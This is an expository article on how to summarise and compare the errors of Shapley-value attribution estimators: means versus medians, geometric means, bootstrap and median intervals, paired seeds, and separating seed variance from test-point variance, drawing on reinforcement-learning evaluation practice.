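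Method A fails too often to be an average of independent, bounded samples. For such averages, *Adalina* gives a tail bound much tighter than Markov's inequality. To keep the error below a threshold with 99% probability, the mean error must be about 21 times smaller than the threshold, rather than the 100 times that Markov's inequality requires. Within the range where the bound applies, at most 3% of runs could have an error of 1 if the estimator had A's mean error. Regression estimators are more prone to large errors, because an unlucky sample of subsets can leave some attributions poorly determined.

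### How many runs a mean needs

The same example shows the main weakness of the mean. In an experiment with ten runs, the chance that none of A's runs is bad is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. The sample mean is then 0.01, and A looks better, just as it does with the median. The standard error is zero, so the error bar doesn't show that bad runs are possible.

With 100 runs, the chance of seeing no bad run drops to 0.6%, but comparing means still leads to the wrong verdict more often than that, because one or two bad runs in 100 do not raise A's average above 0.03.

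| Runs | No bad run appears | Sample mean favours A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 200 | below 0.01% | 2.6% |

The mean reflects the tail of the error distribution only if the experiment has sampled it. For failures this rare, reporting how many runs exceeded a stated error is more informative than averaging them in.

### Other costs and the geometric mean

The harm from an error need not be proportional to its square. If an explanation is useless whenever its error exceeds 0.02, A fails 5% of the time and B always fails. If the limit is 0.05, A still fails 5% of the time but B never does. Averaging the unsquared distance between estimate and truth also reverses the ranking, with a mean of 0.145 for A and 0.173 for B.

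Many users only want to know which features matter most. For them, errors that move all the attributions in the same direction do no harm, because the order stays the same. What counts is the variance of the difference between two features' credits,

$$\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\operatorname{Cov}_{ij},$$

which is small when the credits rise and fall together. Kolpaczki and colleagues designed CMCS with this in mind and measured how far the $k$ features it selects are from the true top $k$. CMCS clearly beat permutation sampling on this measure, even though the two had almost the same mean squared error. The two most accurate methods by squared error, Stratified SVARM and Kernel SHAP, also swapped places.

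A further alternative is the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the errors and then undoes the logarithm. It measures ratios: halving one error and doubling another leaves it unchanged. For A it is $0.01^{0.95} \cdot 1^{0.05} \approx 0.013$, so it favours A over B. The summaries differ in how common bad runs must be before B looks better:

| Summary | Share of bad runs at which B overtakes A |
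|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 2% |
| Mean distance | 8% |
| Geometric mean of squared errors | 24% |
| Median | 50% |

The geometric mean is useful for combining games with errors of very different sizes. In a table by Fumagalli and colleagues, one estimator's mean squared errors on eight games range from 0.00012 to 36. The game with the largest error would account for more than 99% of an ordinary average. A geometric mean gives all eight games equal weight, and changing the units of one game cannot change which method has the lowest average error.

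The main plot in *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) shows the geometric mean of the relative squared error over 30 seeds and 14 games. The ShapleyOG estimator, which chooses each new subset based on earlier results, has the lowest error at all six budgets from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and they report that arithmetic means show the same pattern. They also use a geometric mean to compare ShapleyOG with its slower predecessor. The ratio of their errors ranges from 0.53 to 1.48 across games, with a geometric mean of 1.03. An arithmetic mean would be misleading here because ratios of 0.5 and 2 average to 1.25 whichever method is in the denominator, so each method would look 25% worse than the other.

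Very small errors can dominate the geometric mean, just as very large ones can dominate the arithmetic mean. If nine runs have an error of 0.01 and the tenth run is exact up to rounding, with an error of $10^{-16}$, the geometric mean is about 0.0004. A single error of exactly zero makes it zero. An estimator can therefore score well because of occasional near-perfect runs, which matter little to a user for whom 0.01 is already accurate enough.

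### Regression MSR and the number of runs in practice

Witter and colleagues use the mean error to prove their guarantee, and they also plot it. Their method, Regression MSR, fits a simpler function $f$ to the sampled values of $v$ and computes the Shapley values of $f$ exactly. It then estimates the Shapley values of the remainder $v-f$ by sampling and adds the two sets of values. The better $f$ fits, the less noise is left. In their experiments, $f$ is either linear or a collection of decision trees.

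Cross-fitting keeps the estimate unbiased. It splits the sampled subsets into $k$ groups, fits $f$ on all but one group, uses the held-out group only for the correction, and averages the results after each group has been held out once. Without it, $f$ would be corrected using the same subsets it was fitted to. Cross-fitting with ten groups was more accurate in 90 of 112 combinations of data set and weighting when $f$ was a tree model, but in only 53 when $f$ was linear, so removing the bias brought no clear gain for linear functions. The mean squared error is the right measure for this comparison because it includes both the bias removed and any variance added.

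The proof first bounds the expected squared error for each group. It then applies Markov's inequality to each group with a failure probability of $\delta/k$, so that all $k$ bounds hold together with probability $1-\delta$. This leads to a budget of $k^2 n/(\epsilon\delta)$. A guarantee about the mean alone needs a budget of only $kn/\epsilon$. The first step is enough to prove it, because the expected squared error of an average is at most the average of the expected squared errors. With ten groups and $\delta = 0.25$, this budget is 40 times smaller.

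Witter and colleagues' tables give the mean next to the quartiles, but the mean error is the only summary in their figures. For the general probabilistic values, it is taken over ten runs. Some panels also average over several data sets, so each point includes more errors. On any one data set, however, ten runs would more often than not miss a failure that occurs in 5% of runs.

Other recent papers vary widely in their number of runs. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) reports mean squared errors over 50 runs, except in two panels of one figure, which use 10. The last column of the table below shows how often a failure that affects 5% of runs would never occur in an experiment of each size.

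| Paper | Summary | Runs | Chance of missing a 5% failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witter and colleagues | Mean in figures, with quartiles in tables | 10 | 60% |
| *Adalina* | Mean with standard deviation | 10 | 60% |
| Rundel and colleagues | Geometric mean | 30 per game | 21% |
| *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* | Mean | 50, or 10 in two panels | 8%, or 60% |
| Kolpaczki and colleagues | Mean with standard error | 1,000 | practically zero |

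Kolpaczki and colleagues use games with at most 20 players and compute the exact Shapley values by enumeration. Once a researcher has stored the value of every subset, another run needs no new model evaluations, so there is little reason to stop at ten runs on small games.

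## The case for intervals and paired comparisons

A median or mean from a limited number of runs is random. If one estimator has a median error of 0.020 over 30 runs and another has 0.024, a second set of 30 runs might reverse the order. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that researchers should treat every such figure as a random variable and report an interval with it. On this view, choosing between median and mean matters less than knowing how much chance could have changed the difference between two methods. That difference is easiest to measure when both methods explain the same test points and, where possible, use the same random draws.

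### An interval for a median

An interval for a median requires only the sorted errors and the arithmetic of coin tosses. Each run has an even chance of falling below the true median, so the number of runs that do, $B$, behaves like the number of heads in $n$ tosses. With ten runs, the true median lies between the 2nd and 9th sorted errors unless $B$ is 0, 1, 9 or 10. Those outcomes make up 22 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of tosses, so the interval contains the true median 98% of the time. In general, the interval from the $k$th smallest to the $k$th largest error has coverage

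$$\Pr(k \le B \le n-k).$$

| Runs | Ends of the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1st and 5th | 94% |
| 10 | 2nd and 9th | 98% |
| 30 | 10th and 21st | 96% |
| 100 | 40th and 61st | 96% |

For 95% confidence, *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) takes the largest $k$ for which $\Pr(B<k)$ is at most 2.5%. Five runs are too few, because even their full range covers the median with only 94% probability.

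These intervals require independent runs, but the errors can have any distribution. *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC* (2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for finite samples. Some errors can be infinite, and *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026) uses the intervals partly because it records some results as infinite. The same approach would suit Kernel SHAP, whose regression occasionally has no unique solution.

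The interval narrows with more runs. With 10,000 runs, it extends only from the 4,902nd to the 5,099th sorted error. Its width also depends on how many errors lie near the median. *Statistical Inference for Probability Barycenters and Kolmogorov Moments* (2026) gives the median's approximate standard error as $1/(2\sqrt{n}\,f(m))$, where $f(m)$ is the density of errors at the median $m$. The estimated median is therefore imprecise where errors are sparse, even after many runs.

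The method also works for other quantiles. For the third quartile, the fair coin is replaced by one that lands heads with probability 3/4, and the interval runs from the 66th to the 84th of 100 sorted errors, with 96% coverage. In the three-player game with three permutations, those two errors are usually 1/9 and 1, so the interval shows the jump that a single sample quartile would hide.

### The bootstrap

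The bootstrap can produce an interval for almost any summary. A computer draws $n$ errors with replacement from the $n$ observed, calculates the summary of this resample and repeats the process thousands of times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of a 95% interval. For the earlier example of five errors with a mean of 0.10, the interval for the mean runs from 0.018 to 0.24. It extends further above the mean than below it because a resample can include the largest error, 0.38, several times.

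A bootstrap resample cannot include a failure that the experiment missed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with DQN, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. DQN failed badly in about 5% of runs on a small navigation task. Ten runs happened to include no failure, and their bootstrap interval lay entirely on the optimistic side of the true mean. About 20 runs were enough to correct the interval there, but with a 5% failure rate, 20 runs would include no failure 36% of the time.

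Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap for experiments with several tasks. It resamples the runs separately within each task, so every task keeps its weight, and then calculates the overall summary. In an attribution experiment, the strata would be test points, and the interval would show how much the result might change with new seeds on the same predictions.

With very few runs, these intervals are too narrow. On average, resampling $n$ values gives only $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance of their mean, which is two thirds for three runs. Averaging over many tasks does not remove this bias, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 89% of the time with three runs per task and about 94% with ten. In their own tests, Agarwal and colleagues found percentile intervals reliable from about ten runs and too narrow at three. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion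 Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) nevertheless applies the method to three runs per game.

Researchers can also estimate the spread between runs by bootstrapping the subsets from a single run, which requires no new model evaluations. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) compares this with 300 reruns. One version of the bootstrap slightly underestimated the spread, and the version in the software package shapr slightly overestimated it. Like any measure of the spread between runs, the bootstrap does not measure bias.

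### Differences on the same test point

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the methods is clear. If two independent estimates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the estimates are at least about 3.9 standard errors apart. A 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once they are about 2.8 standard errors apart.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise. Take the first row of the earlier invented table as the errors of method A, and add a method B on the same four test points:

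| | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.0925 |
| Method B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| B − A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0175 |
| B ÷ A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.49 (geometric) |

If we ignore the pairing, the difference of 0.0175 has a standard error of about 0.10, because the third test point is much harder than the others. But it is hard for both methods, so subtracting within each column removes most of this variation. The four differences give a standard error of about 0.005 and a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.033.

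In general,

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y).$$

If both methods have the same variance and their errors have correlation $\rho$, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference as much as multiplying the number of runs by $1/(1-\rho)$. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, derives this factor and tests pairing on a simulated economy, with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039. The paired interval was −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018. Pairing does not change precision when the correlation is zero, and reduces it when the correlation is negative.

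Plain differences give the most weight to test points with large errors. In the table, the third test point contributes 43% of the total difference, although the two methods are proportionally closest there. The geometric mean of the ratios B ÷ A, which averages their logarithms, gives every test point equal weight. It is 1.49 here, so B's error is typically about 50% larger than A's. The median ratio is less sensitive to errors close to zero, and the sorted ratios give an interval for it just as the sorted errors do for the median error.

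A median of paired differences measures something different from a difference of medians. If A's errors on three test points are 1, 2 and 4 and B's are 2, 3 and 0, both medians are 2, so their difference is 0, but the median paired difference is 1 in A's favour. A paper that pairs its data should therefore specify which of the two it reports.

### What a shared seed achieves

Giving two methods the same seed does not guarantee that their random draws match. A random number generator produces one fixed sequence for each seed. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in disease models that take all their random numbers from one sequence. Once one simulation uses a number that the other does not, every later number can serve a different purpose in each, and most of the correlation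 between the two simulations disappears. The paper's method gives each type of decision its own sequence and matches the draws for each simulated person. In some applications, this reduced the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

Attribution estimators have the same problem. Kernel SHAP draws subsets, while permutation sampling draws orders of the players, so the same sequence of random numbers produces unrelated samples. In the versions that Mayer and Wüthrich compare, each draw also takes two evaluations in Kernel SHAP but two per feature in permutation sampling. A shared seed makes each result reproducible, but it may not make the comparison more precise.

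The methods can always share the test point, the fitted model and the background data. Two regression estimators that accept any sample of subsets could also use the same subsets and evaluations, which would separate the effect of the regression from that of the sampling. A researcher who wants to pair seeds should use one generator to choose test points and another for the estimator, then measure the correlation between the paired results. Pairing can fail even when the code is identical. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the same game-playing algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were barely correlated, because calculations on graphics processors are not fully deterministic.

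### Win shares and error curves

The win share is the fraction of paired comparisons in which one method has the smaller error. Agarwal and colleagues use a related measure, the probability of improvement. It compares every run of one method with every run of the other on the same task, counts ties as half and averages over tasks. They applied it to published claims on Procgen, a set of 16 games. One claimed improvement had only a 40–50% chance of beating its predecessor, and several others had a 50–70% chance.

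The win share doesn't measure the size of a loss. In the previous section's example, method A had an error of 0.01 in 95% of runs and 1 in the rest, while method B's error was always 0.03. Method A wins 95% of comparisons, although its mean error is about twice B's. A win share close to half also doesn't show that two methods are nearly equal. When the error has a single direction, a method with half the expected error of another can win as few as 61% of comparisons.

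Win shares can also form a cycle. Suppose three methods have errors of (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) on three test points. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each on two of the three points. All three methods have the same mean and median error.

Plotting the fraction of runs with an error at or below each level avoids having to choose a single number. The curve crosses 50% at the median and 75% at the third quartile, and on a linear axis the area between it and 100% equals the mean error. If one method's curve is never below another's, the first method is at least as good at every quantile and on every measure of harm that grows with the error. If the curves cross, the choice depends on which errors matter. The curves for A and B cross at 0.03. Only A has runs with errors below that level, but all of B's runs have errors of at most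 0.03, compared with 95% of A's.

Agarwal and colleagues promoted such curves for machine-learning scores under the name performance profiles. With 100 independent runs, a 95% confidence band around the whole curve extends about 14 percentage points either way, which is too wide to show whether a method fails in 1% or 5% of runs.

### The evidence from reinforcement learning

Much of this advice reached machine learning through Agarwal and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning. They examined Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that allows a program only two to three hours of practice on each. Training is slow, so most papers had used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small sets of those runs to see how much a published score could have varied.

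The variation was large enough to change conclusions. With the usual summary, the median across games of each game's average score, it took about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. An algorithm called CURL had appeared to beat an older one called DER, but CURL's score was the best of ten checks during training. When both were scored the same way, the evidence strongly favoured DER.

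They criticised both the mean and the median. A few easy games can dominate the mean. On the full Atari benchmark, two algorithms scored above 50 on one game, on a scale where an average human scores 1. The median would not change even if the scores on nearly half of the games were zero. It was also biased when there were few runs, because the median of noisy averages differs systematically from the median of the true averages. For one algorithm, the bias with five runs was about a third of its average improvement over a competitor.

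Their alternative is the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the scores pooled from all games and runs. Bernstein's stabilized median works the same way but averages only the middle quarter. The IQM needed far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement, and it was much less biased than the median.

The bias they found in the median does not apply directly to Musco and Witter's plots, which show the median of individual errors without first averaging the runs on each test point.

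### Adoption and dispute

The advice is now common in reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends bootstrap intervals, and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses the IQM and performance profiles on Atari 100k. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) runs every variant on the same 50 seeds and reports each comparison as the mean of the seed-by-seed differences, with a bootstrap interval.

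The main dispute is over what the IQM discards. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports that DQN occasionally failed catastrophically in nearly every environment tested, for example by learning to jump off a cliff in every episode. Discarding such runs hides a real defect. The paper argues that the IQM is most useful across collections of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible ones would otherwise distort the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the IQM to nine seeds in each environment, discarding the two best and the two worst.

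When many tasks are pooled, the IQM removes whole tasks instead of unusual runs, as Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In *SUN* (2026), one method ranks second by IQM but fifth by median. That method collapsed on some seeds in the two hardest mazes, and the IQM excluded those seeds.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, dispute whether a handful of runs can ever be enough. They ran eight algorithms in 14 simple environments about 334,000 times each, treated the results as the truth and sampled small experiments from them. When all environments were weighted equally, bootstrap intervals became reliable only at around 100 runs per algorithm and environment. This figure is higher than Agarwal and colleagues' ten partly because Jordan and colleagues apply a stricter standard, requiring the intervals for all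 algorithms to hold at once. They also prefer the mean to the IQM when reliability matters, because the mean includes the worst runs.

### When repeated seeds overturn a gain

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated small language models that other groups had trained further to solve mathematical problems. One common test, AIME'24, has 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Across 20 seeds, scores on the small tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points.

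The re-evaluation used ten seeds on this test and the same software and hardware for every model. The table adds approximate 95% intervals for the gain over the starting model, calculated from the published means and standard deviations:

| Model | Score ± standard deviation | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 0.2 | −5 to 5 |
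| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 6.0 | 1 to 11 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 | 3 to 14 |

The original OpenRS paper reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, including this one. The new result is clearly incompatible with a gain of ten points. DeepScaleR's improvement held up, even though its one-standard-deviation range overlaps that of the starting model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues count STILL-3 among the models without a significant improvement, but the interval for its gain on this test excludes zero. Their overall verdict may still be right, because STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on the following year's test, and among this many comparisons some intervals will exclude zero by chance. The lost gains also had causes other than seeds. Hardware alone could change one model's score by up to 8%, and the original papers had used different settings and software.

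Detecting small gains takes many more seeds than this. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained language models for text classification and question answering with 100 seeds each. In 9 of 11 cases, the standard deviation of the F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, was above 0.075. They note that papers have treated gains below 0.02 as evidence of improvement. If runs are independent and the standard deviation is 0.075, each method would need about 108 seeds to narrow the 95% interval for the difference between two methods to ±0.02.

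### Applying the advice to attribution errors

Intervals and pairing carry over to attribution errors, but the interquartile mean (IQM) does not. In the Atari benchmark, the extreme values that distort the mean are mostly very high scores on easy games, so trimming them removes exaggerated successes, whereas extreme attribution errors are failures. For Kernel SHAP on IRIS at a budget of $10n$, the IQM would discard the quarter of runs with errors above 0.034, which are the runs a user most needs to know about. It would also favour A over B, by 0.01 to 0.03.

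Agarwal and colleagues mention a measure that does the opposite, the mean score of the worst quarter of runs. For errors, this is the mean of the largest quarter, which is about 0.21 for A and 0.03 for B. Reporting it next to the median would show A's weakness.

Detecting rare failures still requires many runs. The largest observed error has at least a 95% chance of reaching the 95th percentile of the error distribution after 59 runs, and the 99th percentile after 299. A count of failures should have an interval too. The Wilson interval, which *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses for success rates, extends to a failure rate of 7.1% after 50 runs without a failure, and to 28% after ten.

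Most attribution experiments can be repeated often enough to report these numbers. A single training run in Agarwal and colleagues' study took three to five hours, but rerunning an estimator on a small game with stored values takes almost no time. With 1,000 runs, a 95% interval for the 95th percentile goes from roughly the 936th to the 964th sorted error, so attribution studies have little reason to accept the compromises that reinforcement learning makes when it has only three or five runs. Tamine and colleagues use 30 repetitions and shade one standard error either side of the mean. Such a band contains the true mean only about two times in three, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

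Making many comparisons at once remains a problem even with more runs. Musco and Witter's eight data sets and six budgets give 48 comparisons for each pair of methods, and on average two or three of 48 separate 95% intervals would miss the true value. Dividing the allowed error rate by 48 corrects for this. For a median over 100 runs, the correction widens the interval modestly, from the 40th to 61st sorted errors to the 34th to 67th.

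The constraint applies again when the players are training examples. Pairing is most valuable in that case. If the errors of two methods have a correlation of 0.9, ten paired runs estimate the difference between them as precisely as 100 unpaired runs.

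## Seeds and test points as different kinds of repetition

A hundred runs can mean 100 sets of random draws for one prediction, one set for each of 100 predictions, or ten sets for each of ten predictions. All three produce 100 errors and similar-looking quartile plots, but the errors vary for different reasons. Rerunning the estimator on one prediction with new seeds shows the estimator's own randomness. A new test point changes the value function and the true attributions, so the spread across test points also shows how much harder some predictions are to explain than others.

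### Three sources of variance

Suppose an experiment runs each of $S$ seeds on each of $T$ test points, which statisticians call a fully crossed design. If $\mu$ is the average error over all possible seeds and test points, each error splits into four parts:

$$e(s,t) = \mu + a_t + b_s + c_{st}.$$

The term $a_t$ is the difference between $\mu$ and the average error at test point $t$ over all seeds, and $b_s$ is the difference between $\mu$ and the average error of seed $s$ over all test points. The interaction $c_{st}$ is the remainder. We call the variances of the three terms $\sigma_T^2$, $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_{ST}^2$.

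A seed can systematically raise or lower the error across all test points only if the test points share random draws. They share draws when a program restarts its random number generator from the same seed before each prediction, because every prediction then uses the same sample of subsets. The interaction between seed and test point is large when a sample reduces the error for some predictions but not others, or when a bad sample increases the error more for hard predictions.

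The average of all $ST$ errors contains the average of $T$ values of $a_t$, of $S$ values of $b_s$ and of $ST$ values of $c_{st}$. By construction, the interaction averages to zero over seeds at every test point and over test points for every seed, so none of these terms correlate with one another and their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{ST}^2}{ST}.$$

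More seeds reduce the last two terms but not the first. With ten test points, even 1,000 seeds give only a very precise average for those ten predictions.

The invented table in the first section, with three seeds and four test points, has an average error of 0.08. The standard error of that average depends on what a repeat of the experiment would change:

| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
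| New seeds, same test points | 0.013 |
| New seeds and new test points | 0.044 |
| All 12 errors treated as independent | 0.026 |

The first figure comes from averaging each row and dividing the standard deviation of the three averages by $\sqrt3$. The second does the same with the four column averages and $\sqrt4$. The second calculation normally leaves out $\sigma_S^2/S$, but in this table the estimate of $\sigma_S^2$ is zero. A spreadsheet gives the third figure by default, but it is wrong for both purposes.

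If a claim concerns only the test points in the experiment, those points are fixed, so the $a_t$ are constants and $\sigma_T^2/T$ vanishes. The remaining variance, averaged over possible choices of test points, is the sum of the other two terms. Comparing the average for each seed across seeds captures both terms. Mitchell and colleagues did this with their 25 seeds and ten predictions.

The formula changes if every test point gets its own independent seeds. No luck is then shared between test points, and the variance becomes

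$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{ST}^2}{ST}.$$

With one run per test point, this is the total variance of a single error divided by $T$, so the ordinary standard error is correct. Using one seed for all test points is much riskier, because the variance is then $\sigma_T^2/T + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{ST}^2/T$, and adding test points doesn't reduce $\sigma_S^2$. This term can't be detected from the spread across test points either, because $b_s$ shifts every error by the same amount. Sharing a single training run across all test points has the same effect.

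For a fixed number of independent runs, the average is most precise if every run uses a new test point. But with only one run per test point, a difficult prediction looks the same as an unlucky draw. With two runs per test point, half the average squared difference between the two errors estimates the variance due to the draws, and the remaining variance comes from the test points. With 100 runs, this means 50 test points instead of 100, so $\sigma_T^2/T$ doubles.

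Adding test points takes little compute on tree models. When computing the true attributions requires enumerating every subset, only seeds can be added with little compute, so extra seeds are worth running even though they leave the first term unchanged.

### The order of summarising

With two kinds of repetition, a researcher also has to decide which to summarise first. Suppose method A has errors of 1, 1 and 10 on three test points, and method B has errors of 2, 2 and 4. Three seeds multiply all errors by 0.5, 1 and 1.5:

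| | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first seed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| A, second seed | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| A, third seed | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15 | 6 |
| B, first seed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, second seed | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
| B, third seed | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The median of A's nine errors is 1.5 and the median of B's is 2, so A has the lower pooled median. If we average over the test points within each seed and then take the median over seeds, A gets 4 and B gets 2.67, so B has the lower error. A paper could describe either result as the median error over three seeds and three test points.

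| Summary | A | B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all nine errors | 1.5 | 2 | A |
| Median over test points, then average over seeds | 1 | 2 | A |
| Average over test points, then median over seeds | 4 | 2.67 | B |
| Average of all nine errors | 4 | 2.67 | B |

The conclusion depends on whether the summary takes a median or an average over test points. The average includes A's large error on the third point, which the median would leave out. Taking a median over seeds afterwards doesn't remove that error, because it is already in every seed's average.

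The pooled median suits someone who wants to explain one arbitrary prediction and will run the estimator once. An auditor who explains thousands of predictions in one batch and cares about the total error needs the average error over test points within each seed, and then the spread of those averages over seeds. A paper that reports a median should therefore specify what it averaged before taking the median.

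The example also shows how seeds and test points can interact. A bad seed adds 0.5 to A's error on the first test point and 5 on the third. On a logarithmic scale it adds the same amount to both, so the interaction disappears. This is a reason to analyse the logarithms of errors when bad draws act roughly as multipliers, although the result then describes a geometric mean.

### What published bands and averages describe

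Fumagalli and colleagues test eight value functions and explain 30 randomly selected predictions for each. Two of the value functions come from neural networks, one that predicts the sentiment of 14-token excerpts from film reviews and one that classifies images divided into 16 patches. The other six come from tree models and average over 50 background rows. The plots show medians across the 30 predictions as lines and interquartile ranges as bands.

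The paper doesn't mention running any prediction with more than one seed. Each band therefore combines differences in difficulty between predictions with the randomness of one set of draws per prediction, and it doesn't show how much of its width a rerun with new seeds would reproduce. If the program restarted from the same seed for each prediction, a draw that happened to raise the error for all 30 would shift the whole band without widening it.

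One row of the accompanying table may be based on even less repetition. For the bias-corrected version of FFD-RD, the mean and all three quartiles are equal to one another on each of the two neural networks. Thirty different predictions would be very unlikely to produce four equal values, so the values for each network probably come from a single error.

Liu and colleagues use both kinds of repetition in one six-panel figure, which compares their estimator EASE with existing ones by average relative squared error. EASE uses a fifth of its budget on a pilot sample to decide which subsets to sample next. In four panels, the players are features or image patches, and each curve is an average over 30 explained predictions.

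In the other two panels, the players are the 50 US states. The value of a set of states measures how well a model trained on 500 people from each state in the set predicts which Pennsylvanians earn more than $50,000. This is a single game, so there are no test points to vary, and the curves are averages over 20 estimator seeds.

The six panels look alike but support different conclusions. An average over 20 seeds describes the estimator's expected error in one game, and adding seeds would make that average as precise as needed. It does not show the expected error for another target state or another sample of 500 people, either of which would define a new game. The averages over 30 predictions extend to other predictions from the same model, but they don't show how reliable the estimator is on any single prediction.

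The two income panels also contain an error that more seeds cannot reduce. Computing exact values for 50 players is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues use a long run of an existing estimator, OFA, as the reference. The run uses 200,000 evaluations, 20 times the largest budget in the comparison. All 20 seeds share any error in this reference. For an unbiased estimator, the average measured error is the true error plus the reference's squared distance from the truth.

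By the $1/m$ rule, the reference's expected error is a twentieth of OFA's at the largest budget, which is usually negligible. But if another estimator's error were a tenth of OFA's at that budget, error in the reference would inflate it by about half. This error adds the same amount to the measured error of every unbiased method, so the best method looks closer to its competitors than it is.

Their simulated games introduce another kind of repetition, over the games themselves. They generate each game from random coefficients and average over ten runs on that game, so the averages do not show how results vary between games of the same type. Repeating the comparison with other settings and with 80 and 160 players instead of 40 gives some reassurance, because the rankings mostly stayed the same. The one exception was that the simpler of two versions of EASE overtook the more flexible one as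 the games grew.

Musco and Witter say only that their main plot for Leverage SHAP summarises 100 random runs. The evidence that each run has its own test point is in two appendices. In one, on $\gamma$, they say the randomness between runs comes from the choice of explicand, their word for the test point. In the other, they distinguish the seeds that choose explicands from the seeds that control the sampling.

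The published errors on IRIS are stronger evidence. At a budget of $10n$, Leverage SHAP evaluates every subset, so 100 runs on one test point would give practically the same rounding error each time. But the first quartile is $1.66 \times 10^{-13}$ and the third is $2.69 \times 10^{-10}$, more than 1,000 times as large. The optimised Kernel SHAP also evaluates every subset, and its mean and quartiles match those of Leverage SHAP to three digits. The wide spread and the close match would both make sense if the test point changes from run to run and the two methods explain the same list of test points.

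Musco and Witter don't explicitly state that each run in the main plot changes both the test point and the draws, but the evidence clearly suggests that it does. The band therefore describes single runs on randomly chosen predictions, and its width reflects both the differences between predictions and the estimator's randomness.

| Experiment | Repetitions | What the summary describes |
|---|---|---|
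| Musco and Witter, main plot | 100 runs, apparently each with a new test point and new draws | Single runs on random predictions |
| Fumagalli and colleagues | 30 predictions, no repeated seeds mentioned | Single runs on random predictions |
| Liu and colleagues, income panels | 20 seeds in one game | Average error in that game |
| Liu and colleagues, feature panels | 30 predictions | Average error over predictions |
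| Mitchell and colleagues | 25 seeds on the same 10 predictions | Average error on those predictions |

### How dividing by the attributions' length weights test points

The spread across test points also depends on how a paper defines the error. Musco and Witter and Liu and colleagues report the relative squared error, and Fumagalli and colleagues the plain mean squared error. In an average over test points, dividing by the squared length of the true attributions acts as a weight:

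$$\frac1T\sum_t \frac{\|\tilde\phi_t-\phi_t\|^2}{\|\phi_t\|^2} = \frac1T\sum_t w_t\,\|\tilde\phi_t-\phi_t\|^2, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{\|\phi_t\|^2}.$$

Suppose the true attributions have a squared length of 1 on one prediction and 0.01 on another. The same miss then counts 100 times as much on the second prediction, which can reverse a ranking:

| | First prediction | Second prediction | Average |
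|---|---|---|---|
| A, squared distance | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.0051 |
| B, squared distance | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.0022 |
| A, relative squared error | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B, relative squared error | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.022 |

B's error is less than half of A's by squared distance but more than twice A's by relative error. Dividing the total squared distance by the total squared length gives 0.010 for A and 0.0044 for B. This ratio has no units, like the relative error, but it weights the predictions as the squared distance does.

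A median has no such weights, but the division still affects it by changing the order of the errors and therefore which prediction is in the middle.

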